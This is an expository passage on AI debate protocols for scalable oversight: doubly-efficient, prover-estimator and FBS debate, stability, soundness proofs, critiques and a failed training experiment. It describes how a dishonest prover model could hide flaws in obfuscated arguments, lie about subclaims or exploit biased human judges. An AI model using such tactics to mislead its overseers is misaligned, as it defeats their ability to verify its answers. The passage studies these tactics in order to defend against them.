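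But Bob needs a factor to win. There are about 10³⁰⁸ numbers up to the square root, and as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on prover-estimator debate, no known polynomial-time algorithm can factor such a number. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she can write down the intervals without them.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find one is weak evidence about Alice's claim. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because they had no such obvious sign of dishonesty.

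Barnes and Christiano conclude that if honest debaters have limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. For polynomial-time debaters, the range of questions that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to a class called *MA*. A "yes" answer in MA has a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time checker, which may toss coins, can verify with high probability. Many expert judgments have no such proof. A physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because of intuitions built up over hundreds of problems, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

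### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which a polynomial-time honest debater can always win, whichever side it is on, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The judge must use much less time than the honest debater and may ask for only a few human judgments. Cryptography often limits the attacker's computing power, but these protocols limit the honest debater's, because a strategy that no real model could carry out would be useless.

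The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation or argument that leads to her answer.
2. Bob repeats the work and points to a step that does not follow from the earlier steps it uses.
3. The judge checks that step alone. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

For a computation of T steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T · log T, and the judge needs at most one human judgment. In the earlier legal contract example, the debaters predict what people would say about each clause, and the judge asks a real person only about the clause they dispute.

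This protocol prevents the factoring trick. To argue that 8,633 is prime, Alice has to write out all 91 divisions with their remainders. Bob does the same divisions and finds that she has given a false remainder for 89. For the 617-digit number, she would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ lines, far more than the protocol allows. An honest debater can show that the number is composite by writing out the whole Miller–Rabin calculation.

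Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version of debate for questions that people don't always answer the same way. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice has to decide which studies to include. She predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the fraction who find a serious flaw is close enough to three quarters. The debaters also choose random numbers jointly, because a dishonest debater who controlled them could steer the result while making every step look plausible.

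Small errors in many predictions could add up, so this version needs a limit on how much they affect the final answer. If no prediction is off by more than δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end must change by less than K · δ, for some fixed K. The number of human judgments then grows with K² but not with the length of the computation. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, so for a computation of 10,000 steps, K must be well below 100.

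The number of judgments does not grow, but it can still be very large. The published protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and requires 192 · d² · log 100 judgments about the disputed step, or about 20 million at K = 1. A version of the theorem that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants. A practical debate would use far fewer raters, but the published proof would not cover it. The guarantee for a single debate is also modest. An honest Alice with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

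The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out a complete argument that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this in the prover-estimator paper with a model that writes software. In the original form of debate, a critic can focus on one suspicious function, and the model has to explain only that part. In doubly-efficient debate, the model must document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance.

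The protocol also can't help when no such document of manageable length exists. A powerful model might quickly reach a correct answer by a route that people could not check even with a lot of time. If a problem calls for a solution, such as a plan, as well as an argument, the theorem assumes the honest debater already has the solution and does not cover the work of finding it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a "major obstacle" to provably correct protocols, one that prover-estimator debate and later work try to overcome without requiring the full argument.

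### How little the judge has to read

A complete argument is expensive for the debaters to write, but the judge can skip nearly all of it. In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, defined the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the correct verdict. For any function that a circuit can compute,

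debate query complexity ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3

The proof uses the same idea as the simplest doubly-efficient protocol. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit, and Bob gives the number of a gate where she has made a mistake. In a circuit of about a million gates, this number takes 20 bits. The judge reads it and three more bits, Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, so 23 bits are enough to check a computation with about a million steps.

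The paper gives around 20 as the number of bits the judge must read from a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. This is close to the minimum, since any function that depends on all million bits requires the judge to read at least about 20. The upper bound, however, depends on the circuit, and rises to only 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to essentially all of PSPACE by having Alice also write out the judge's computation, so that Bob can point to a mistake in it. For every problem in this class, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input length.

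These results measure only how much the judge reads. They assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether reading so little is enough when the debaters' power is limited. A judge would probably have to read fewer than 100 bits to settle the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but with the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, the debaters would still need more than 10¹⁵⁰ steps to work out what to write.

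## Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-estimator debate* is a form of AI debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw in an argument. One model, the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to them. The prover earns points mainly by betting that these probabilities are wrong, so on average it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the protocol in June 2025 for arguments too long to write out in full, which doubly-efficient debate would require. In July 2026 they revised the paper to correct an error in its main theorem.

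### The rounds and the bets

The prover, Alice, says whether a claim is true or false, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that it is true. A random draw then comes up "true" with that probability, and Alice gets one point if it matches her answer. If she says "true" and Bob gives 80%, she gets 0.8 points on average.

The debate then runs for d rounds, each with five steps:

1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, or she declines to bet.
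2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, turns answers to the subclaims into a verdict on the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers. Together these determine his probability for each single subclaim.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). This settles Alice's bet.
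5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round. Bob's probability for it stands.

If Alice bet "too low", she receives

stake × (verdict − Bob's probability for the claim)

and if she bet "too high", she receives the negative of this amount. After the last round she makes one more bet, and a human judge settles it by deciding whether the remaining claim is true. Bob loses whatever Alice wins. To stop Alice from adapting her evidence to the path the debate has taken, a copy of her that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the judge.

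The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ from one bet to the next. With ρ = 4 and two rounds, the bets are worth 1, 4 and 16 points, and the judge settles the last one.

The bets before the last one test whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he gives the main claim 30% and Alice bets "too low". If his probabilities for the subclaims imply an 80% chance that the main claim is true, she wins half a point on average. Bob can avoid this loss by choosing subclaim probabilities that fit his 30%. But if the main claim is true, some of those probabilities must be wrong, and Alice can bet on one of them at a higher stake.

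### Spreading the doubt

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which. In the older form of debate, Bob had to challenge one subclaim and would usually pick a true one. In prover-estimator debate, he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and gives equal probability to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. The verdict is then always "false", so Alice wins nothing in the first round.

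Each single subclaim now has a probability of 90%. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's number is too low by 1/10, or 1/q in general. If she bets "too low", she wins a tenth of the stake nine times out of ten. One time in ten she has picked the false subclaim and loses nine tenths of the stake. Her average gain is

(1 − 1/q) · (1/q) − (1/q) · (1 − 1/q) = 0

If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob spreads his remaining 10% doubt over ten new subclaims, giving each 1%, or 1/q². He never learns where the flaw is, but his uncertainty is accurate, so Alice has no profitable bet.

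### How stable an argument has to be

The same tactic could hurt an honest prover. Bob might deny a true claim by placing a little doubt on each of many subclaims, so that no single probability is far off. The protocol therefore needs arguments in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whatever probabilities Bob gives to the combinations of answers,

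Pr[the verdict on the claim is wrong] ≤ ρ × (his largest error on any single subclaim)

For arguments that count evidence, ρ is easy to compute. Suppose m true subclaims support the claim, and the verdict changes only if at least t of them fail. If Bob's doubt about each one is at most δ, the expected number of failures is at most mδ, so the probability of a wrong verdict is at most mδ/t. Bob can reach this limit by making the failures come in groups of exactly t, so ρ = m/t.

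| Argument | Supporting subclaims (m) | Failures that change the verdict (t) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with two thirds in favour | 2/3 of all | 1/6 of all | 4 |
| Majority vote with 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Chain of q steps that must all hold | q | 1 | q |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* illustrates the first two cases with a research claim that counts as justified if most published papers support it. If two thirds of the papers support the claim, a few mistaken ones make no difference, but if only 50 out of 99 do, one mistaken paper reverses the conclusion. The paper also shows that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, an older measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs can alter its output.

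Fully searching an argument with q subclaims per claim and d levels requires examining q^d endpoints. In prover-estimator debate, the corresponding number is ρ^d. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels, full search covers 970,299 endpoints, but with a two-thirds majority at every level, ρ is 4 and the number is 4³ = 64. For a chain in which every step must hold, ρ equals q, so the protocol does not reduce the number.

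### What the 2026 version corrected

The error in the 2025 theorem came from the definition of stability, which used *conditional* probabilities, so Bob's probability for the third subclaim could depend on the answers already drawn for the first two. The corrected version uses *marginal* probabilities, which are his probabilities for each subclaim averaged over all answers to the others. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post that accompanied the preprint, describes the older protocol.

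The ten subclaims with one hidden flaw show how using conditional probabilities can make Bob lose even when his beliefs are as accurate as they can be. In a tenth of all debates, the random draw makes the first nine subclaims true, so Bob's conditional probability for the tenth is 0. But the draw is based only on Bob's beliefs and carries no information about where the flaw is. The tenth subclaim is still true nine times out of ten, so Alice can pick it, bet that 0 is too low and win 0.9 times the stake on average. Bob's marginal probability for the tenth subclaim stays at 90% whatever the draw produces, so Alice can't profit on average by betting against it.

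The change also affects which arguments count as stable. The 2025 definition required the error in the verdict to be smaller than the largest error on a subclaim (ρ below 1). With marginal probabilities, no argument whose verdict can change meets this requirement. For instance, Bob might believe there is a 90% chance that all the evidence holds and a 10% chance that it all fails together. Each subclaim is then off by 0.1, and so is the verdict.

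Brown-Cohen and Irving used independent evidence to make arguments stable, combining it by majority vote, a technique von Neumann developed to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. For example, each step in a ten-step chain might have five pieces of evidence and hold if at least three of them do. If each piece independently fails 10% of the time, a step fails 0.9% of the time and the whole chain about 8% of the time. The error in the verdict is then smaller than the error on a single piece of evidence, as the 2025 definition requires.

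Under the marginal definition, Bob may treat failures of evidence as correlated. He can believe that exactly one of the ten steps fails, each with equal probability, because three of its five pieces of evidence fail together. He then gives each piece only a 6% chance of failing, but the verdict is always "false". This makes ρ equal to 1/0.06, or about 17, which is higher than the 10 of the unsupported chain. Repeating the evidence therefore does not make a chain stable under this definition.

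### Completeness and soundness

The guarantee for honest provers assumes that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument at every level. In the two-round example with ρ = 4, suppose she defends a true claim and Bob gives it a probability of 0. She gets nothing from the first draw and bets "too low" at a stake of 1 point. Bob now has these options:

- He gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims. The verdict is "true", and Alice wins 1 point.
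- He keeps the verdict at "false". By stability, his probability for at least one subclaim must be off by 1/4 or more. Alice picks that one and bets on it at a stake of 4 points. If Bob is accurate in the second round, she wins 4 × 1/4 = 1 point.
- He stays consistent in the second round as well. One of the new subclaims must then be off by at least 1/16, and when the judge settles the last bet, Alice wins 16 × 1/16 = 1 point.

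Mixing these strategies doesn't help Bob. If he tells the truth from the start, Alice gets her point from the first draw. An honest prover therefore earns at least one point on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

A dishonest prover meets an estimator whose probabilities leave almost no profitable bets. That leaves the point from the first draw, and on average over many questions she collects it about as often as her answers are right. If we divide all payments by ρ^d, so that the largest stake is 1, the two halves of the guarantee are:

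- Completeness: an honest Alice has an expected score of at least 1/ρ^d on every question with a suitable argument.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps her average score to at most Pr[Alice's answer is right]/ρ^d + η.

Here η is an error that a larger estimator can reduce. The 2025 theorem had the same two parts, but with 1/n in place of 1/ρ^d, where n is the length of the question, and with a small additional loss in the completeness part.

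Now suppose every question has a suitable argument, Bob always plays his best reply, and training has brought Alice's average score to within α of the best she could achieve. Then

share of wrong answers ≤ ρ^d · (η + α)

For ρ = 4 and five rounds, η + α must be less than about 0.00001 to keep the share below 1%. Training has to be this precise because the honest score of 1/1,024 is small compared with the largest stake.

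With the same numbers, a single debate rarely exposes a liar. Suppose Alice hides one flaw among four subclaims in each of five rounds and bets only at the end, when the stake is 1,024 times the one point an honest prover earns. Bob's remaining doubt is 1/1,024. In 1,023 of 1,024 debates, she wins one point, as an honest prover would, and in the other she loses 1,023 points. Her average is zero, but a training run needs thousands of such debates before that average becomes visible.

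Only completeness requires stability. If a true claim has no stable argument, an honest prover may score too low, but lying still doesn't raise the prover's score against a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can therefore use the prover's average score to judge whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to its best reply, because a high score could otherwise mean that the prover has learned to beat a poor estimator.

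### An estimator that exists but that nobody can compute

The soundness proof treats Alice as a critic of Bob's probabilities. It shows that some estimator's probabilities are outcome indistinguishable from the truth to this particular prover, meaning that no small circuit that calls her strategy can distinguish correct answers from answers drawn from those probabilities. Her bets serve as tests of this, because a bet that reliably made money would distinguish the two.

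Alice's winnings in a round depend on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. Replacing these with the correct answers changes her average winnings by at most a small δ, since otherwise her bet would be a successful test. With the correct answers, the verdict is the truth about the current claim, so she is betting only on whether Bob's previous probability for that claim was too low or too high. A bet that did this well would be a successful test of his earlier probabilities, so she can gain at most another δ from it. Each round therefore contributes at most 2δ, and the first draw adds another δ. Over five rounds, the total error η is about 11δ.

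The proof constructs these probabilities with *online gradient descent*, which makes repeated small corrections in the direction that reduces the current error. It works much like the audit-and-correct loop for multicalibration, but it corrects a whole distribution over the 2^q combinations of answers, which all start out equally likely. Whenever a test still has an advantage of at least δ, the method shifts probability towards the combinations that the test associates with the truth. It makes at most a constant times 2^q/δ² corrections. The construction starts with the first round because Bob's probabilities there affect which subclaims Alice picks later.

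Nobody can run this procedure, because searching for a successful test requires comparing Bob's probabilities with the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to find. In multicalibration, the learner has data on people whose outcomes are known, but here computing the correct answers could take exponential time. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, not that ordinary training can find one or a good enough substitute.

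The estimator can also be large. In the corrected version, the bound on its size contains the factor

q · 2^(3q)

which is about 1,500 for q = 3 and about 10¹⁰ for q = 10. The exponential growth comes from working with all 2^q combinations of answers. For 99 subclaims the factor is about 10⁹¹, so the theorem offers nothing practical for the majority vote of 99 papers, the case where stability saves the most. Alice would have to split the papers into small groups over several levels, and each additional level multiplies the search by another factor of ρ.

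Narrow arguments have smaller overheads but need many levels before the saving outweighs them. Suppose each claim has three true subclaims and is decided by majority vote. The verdict changes only if two of the three fail, so ρ = 1.5. With ten levels, ρ^d is about 58, while full search has 59,049 endpoints. But the bound on the estimator's size also grows with 1/η², and the guarantee is meaningful only if η is below 1/ρ^d. Together with a factor of 1,536, this makes the bound at least 1,536 × 58², or about 5 million, even before the remaining factors are included. Ignoring those factors, the bound drops below full search only after about 26 levels. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the opponents as using "comparable compute", which is true in the sense of complexity theory, where q is a constant and problems can grow without limit.

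### Bob has to know his opponent

Soundness guarantees that a good estimator exists for each prover, but the estimator may have to change when the prover does. If Alice learns a new way to hide flaws, her new bets may win against probabilities that made her old bets worthless. This is the weaker order of moves, in which the output may depend on the critic.

The matching solution concept is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader, Alice, chooses the strategy that does best when the follower, Bob, makes his best reply. Training should therefore let Bob catch up after each change in Alice, for example by updating him more often than Alice. While Bob lags behind, Alice's score can reward dishonesty.

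*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* lists this as one of two weaknesses of the protocol. It favors a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the opponent does and is usually much easier to train. The second weakness is that soundness holds only on average over a chosen distribution of questions. A prover that lies about one question in a thousand loses only about a thousandth of its score, and the lies may all concern the questions that matter most. The judge also can't tell from the score in one debate who was right.

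### Honest arguments that the protocol rejects

Barnes, who reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, responded to the forum post in 2025. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Barnes also thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020.

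Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked why the result should not substantially change people's views, since obfuscated arguments now threatened only completeness. Barnes replied that completeness had always been the problem, because a judge can keep soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

Barnes also objected that the 2025 definition of stability was very strong, because it excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The 2026 definition assigns such a proof a value, ρ = q, so the protocol can formally handle it. But at that value the protocol saves nothing over full search, so the practical objection still stands.

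If the developers choose a smaller ρ, the honest prover scores lower. Suppose the stakes grow by a factor of 4 each round, and Alice's argument at each level is a chain of ten steps. Bob can deny her true claim and spread his doubt evenly across the steps, so that his error shrinks by a factor of 10 each round. After five rounds, Alice wins 0.4⁵, or about 0.01 points, instead of 1. A liar with an obfuscated chain averages zero, so their scores barely differ.

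How much this matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes saw hope in the possibility that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most claims, or that debaters can usually find compact, stable arguments for what they know. In the human experiments, honest debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. But Barnes thought counterexamples were easy to find, and cited one from Christiano in which a model has learned to translate a language without any examples of translations. The model may translate a sentence correctly and still have no argument for the translation that a person could check.

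The other hope was for a protocol that detects when debaters could quickly tell which branch contains a flaw. Mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma at once because they understand the concepts behind it, but nobody has a similar shortcut for factoring a large number. A protocol that could distinguish these cases might accept some long, unstable arguments without also accepting obfuscated ones.

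Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. One example suggested in the discussion was that the largest person alive is a man. This is almost certainly true if a random man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, and almost certainly false if he is slightly less likely than not. A small error in that probability around 50% therefore reverses the conclusion.

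Pfau proposed to measure how common stable arguments are with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that. Irving wanted more experiments with human participants and agreed with Barnes that these experiments should aim for very reliable answers instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

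### A prover that knows more than the estimator

A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theorem assumes both have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. If Alice is stronger or very different, the result fails because she can find arguments that Bob can't defend against. Irving concluded that any such result needs some sort of "B knows what A knows" invariant.

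The loss in such a case can be as large as the whole reward for honesty. In the earlier example, a false claim has ten subclaims, one of them false. Say the stakes grow tenfold per round over two rounds, so the bets are worth 1, 10 and 100 points. Bob again gives each subclaim 90%. This time Alice knows which subclaim is false, and she picks a true one and bets, at a stake of 10 points, that 90% is too low. If Bob raises his estimate to 100%, she wins 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. If he spreads the remaining doubt over the next ten subclaims, each estimate is off by 0.01, and she wins 100 × 0.01 = 1 point from the judge's decision. Either way she earns as much as an honest prover, and the judge sees only a true subclaim.

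Using copies of the same model for both roles helps, but may not be enough if Alice built the argument around a flaw she remembers. Irving suggested also letting Bob read Alice's reasoning or the text she is working from. This assumes that Alice's reasoning shows what she knows, which the bets cannot enforce.

Charlie Steiner raised the separate problem that human judges may have consistent biases. If judges rate claims with a negative tone as improbable, Alice can choose subclaims where their judgments conflict. Bob then loses points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving agreed that this was a serious issue and that biased human judgments could make the protocol unsafe even if training worked perfectly.

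### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on passages often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a stronger commercial model replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep up with changes in the prover.

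Neither the prover nor the estimator improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training steps. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

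Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by small adjustments can learn. They add that the result does not refute the framework. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the rewards were noisy because the judging model was inconsistent. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the bets would reward honesty in a prover that can learn to exploit them.

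The estimator's failure is more informative because its task was easier than in the real protocol. Guan and Hou trained it directly to match the judging model's answers to individual subclaims, whereas in the protocol the judge evaluates only the last claim. The estimator still did not learn to give accurate probabilities. The experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws, so it did not test the protocol's main purpose, which is to remove the incentive to make obfuscated arguments.

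## A debate protocol that holds on every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen in October 2026, introduces a debate protocol that can expose a false claim on each individual question, not just on average, whatever strategy the prover has learned. The protocol is called *FBS debate* after fractional block sensitivity, the measure it uses. It handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those with arguments in which small errors in the parts can't overturn the whole. The main change is that Alice must commit to an answer for every subclaim, and Bob no longer estimates probabilities of truth.

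### The rounds

Suppose an AI agent has written a paper in quantitative social science, and Alice defends one of its claims. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. Alice says whether the claim is true. Each of the d rounds then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says whether each one is true. If the rule, applied to her answers, doesn't give the verdict she is defending, she loses.
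2. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. In the next round, Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.

After the last round, a human judge answers the one remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

### Fractional block sensitivity

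A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them reverses the verdict. Suppose the verdict is the majority vote of five subclaims, and Alice says that four are true and one is false. Reversing two of the four turns a 4–1 vote into 2–3, so any two of those four form a sensitive block.

*Fractional block sensitivity* measures how many sensitive blocks fit into an argument without overlapping, if blocks may also count in fractions. It gives each block B a weight w_B and is the solution of a linear program:

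maximise the sum of all w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1

In the example, the four subclaims form six pairs, and each subclaim belongs to three of them. Every pair can therefore have a weight of 1/3, for a total of 2.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each subclaim i:

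minimise the sum of all tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ 0 and, for every sensitive block, the weights of its subclaims add up to at least 1

In the example, the four subclaims get a weight of 1/2 each and the fifth gets 0, so the total is again 2.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight in the dual. To see why this works, suppose Alice is defending a wrong verdict. Her answers to the subclaims produce that verdict, and the correct answers would produce the opposite one. The subclaims she has answered wrongly therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ, since otherwise she would have lost in step 2. So

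Pr[Bob picks a subclaim with a wrong answer] ≥ 1/ρ

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, so Alice gains nothing from hiding a flaw where neither of them can find it.

Picking each subclaim with equal probability would often work less well. Suppose a claim holds only if a dataset is genuine and most of nine replications succeeded, and Alice says that all ten subclaims are true. One wrong answer about the dataset would reverse the verdict, but it would take five wrong answers about the replications to do so. The dual gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each replication a weight of 1/5, for a total of 2.8. Bob therefore picks the dataset 36% of the time and each replication 7% of the time. If he picked uniformly among the ten subclaims, he would miss a lie about the dataset nine times out of ten.

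For votes like these, Bob can work out the weights by symmetry. For a majority vote of 99 papers, where the guarantee of prover-estimator debate was of no practical use, he only has to do one division. An arbitrary rule may have almost 2^q sensitive blocks, so solving the program directly is practical only when q is small.

### What the debates cost

If Alice's main answer is wrong, there is at least a 1/ρ chance in each round that she will have to defend another wrong answer in the next. After d rounds,

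Pr[Alice loses] ≥ 1/ρ^d

For ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1/1,024, so a single debate will usually miss a lie. The debaters must repeat the debate, and Alice's claim fails if she loses even once. About 1,000 debates expose a false claim at least 63% of the time, and about 4,700 do so at least 99% of the time. The number of debates has to grow in proportion to ρ^d · log n for the chance of a miss to shrink as fast as a power of 1/n, where n is the length of the question.

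Each debate ends with one human judgment. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims over five levels, a full search of the argument would require 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, human judgments. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce these to one, but the debaters would still need to work through all 9.5 billion endpoints.

Barnes's objection about correct arguments in which errors can accumulate also applies here. If the limit is 4 and Alice presents a chain of ten steps that must all hold, she loses immediately, even if every step is correct.

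### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Bob's probabilities depend only on the agreed rule and the answers he sees, so unlike the estimator in prover-estimator debate, he doesn't have to adapt to his opponent. The same procedure works against every Alice, including one with unlimited computing power, and a short program could carry it out. The only randomness is in Bob's choice, so the procedure doesn't rely on a typical mix of questions either. A prover that lies about one question in a thousand is as likely to be caught on that question as one that lies about all of them.

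In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in their revised paper on prover-estimator debate that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Four of that paper's six authors then designed this protocol, which does not need one. The protocol also removes a difficulty that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue. In this protocol, Bob chooses the subclaim, and Alice only has to know the right answers.

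*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* concludes that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she wins every debate, whatever Bob does. Over enough debates, Bob almost certainly exposes a false claim, no matter what Alice does. But within a single debate, Bob would do better to go straight to the lie if he knew where it was.

The result for Alice holds only if she has an argument within the limit. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a claim. An honest Alice loses in step 2, because one mistaken paper would reverse the verdict. If she instead says that only 33 papers support it, she lies about 17 papers, but her answers pass the sensitivity check. If she can hide her lies equally well in all five rounds, she loses only about one debate in a thousand. Developers who rewarded each debate separately would therefore teach her to lie about such questions.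 If a single loss in 4,700 debates is enough to reject a claim, the lie almost always fails too.

Even where honesty wins, Alice can still choose which true arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a participant in doubly-efficient debate can slightly bias its reports to reveal information about an unrelated hypothesis and still win.

### What the guarantee is relative to

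FBS debate is sound however much computing power the prover has. Limits on computing power matter only for the honest Alice, who must be able to find a suitable split at every step and answer all its subclaims. With these numbers, she must give 495 answers per debate.

The guarantee is still relative to the human judge, because a final subclaim counts as true if the judge says it is. Even rare mistakes by the judge matter when one loss is decisive. If the judge makes a random error in one of every thousand judgments, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 4,700 debates about 99% of the time.

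The guarantee also depends on the agreed rule, because the proof assumes that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct verdict on the claim. Suppose everyone agrees that a statistical assumption is justified if most published papers support it, but journals rarely publish papers that find against it. Alice can then answer every subclaim truthfully, win every debate and still be wrong. The rule can reduce this risk by rejecting any split whose validity people can't easily check, but this also excludes some valid arguments.

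### Why the cost can't fall much further

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that the cost of about ρ^d is close to the minimum. The proof considers a tree of subclaims in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. It treats Bob and the judge as a single checker, who sees the whole tree in advance, may talk to Alice without limit, and can look up m human judgments. For any such checker, there is a second set of possible human judgments that reverses the verdict on the main claim, but that the checker can hardly distinguish from the first:

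| Pr[checker accepts under the first set] − Pr[checker accepts under the second set] | ≤ m/ρ^d

The left-hand side is the checker's advantage as a distinguisher. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, 100 judgments give an advantage of at most 10%. A checker needs at least 1,004 judgments to be right 99% of the time under both sets, and FBS debate uses 4,700.

The argument uses the original linear program, whose solution gives a liar a strategy for hiding a lie, just as the dual's solution gives Bob a strategy for choosing where to look. Let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree. If the liar picks a sensitive block of final subclaims with probability proportional to its weight, each subclaim is in the chosen block with probability at most 1/R. A checker who looks up m judgments therefore finds one from the block with probability at most m/R, and otherwise sees nothing unusual. Each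 subclaim in a block can be reversed by a block one level down, so the sensitivities multiply and R is at least ρ^d.

This bound is *instance-wise*, meaning that it applies to each question according to the sensitivity of that question's argument, rather than only showing that some hard questions exist. It assumes that the final subclaims are all different, since one judgment would settle identical ones. It counts the judgments that Bob looks up or predicts himself, so doubly-efficient debate isn't a counterexample, even though it asks a person only one question.

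The other crucial assumption is that human judgment is a black box that people can query but not inspect. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes this assumption, and the bound shows that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better without relaxing it. The classical result *IP = PSPACE* shows how much relaxing the assumption could help, since a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true statement in PSPACE.

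The proof of that result rewrites a computation as polynomials and tests them at random points. For example, "x and y" becomes x · y, which gives the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1 but also has a value at x = 5 and y = 7. A person can judge whether a contract is fair with or without a certain clause, but not whether it is fair when the variable representing that clause is set to 5. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* considers it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. It leaves open whether a weaker relaxation might help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

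### Proofs with a single prover

Chen and colleagues also drop the second debater, because debate requires two equally capable models, one of them truthful. Their verifier instead questions a single untrusted prover. No such method can work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle, since the result may depend on every oracle answer and the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore make one of two extra assumptions.

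The first is that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In the simplest version, the prover records every question and answer, commits to this record by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, and proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the verifier checks 2/ε of them at random. For ε = 0.1, the verifier makes 20 checks, and the chance of finding no wrong answer is at most about 12%.

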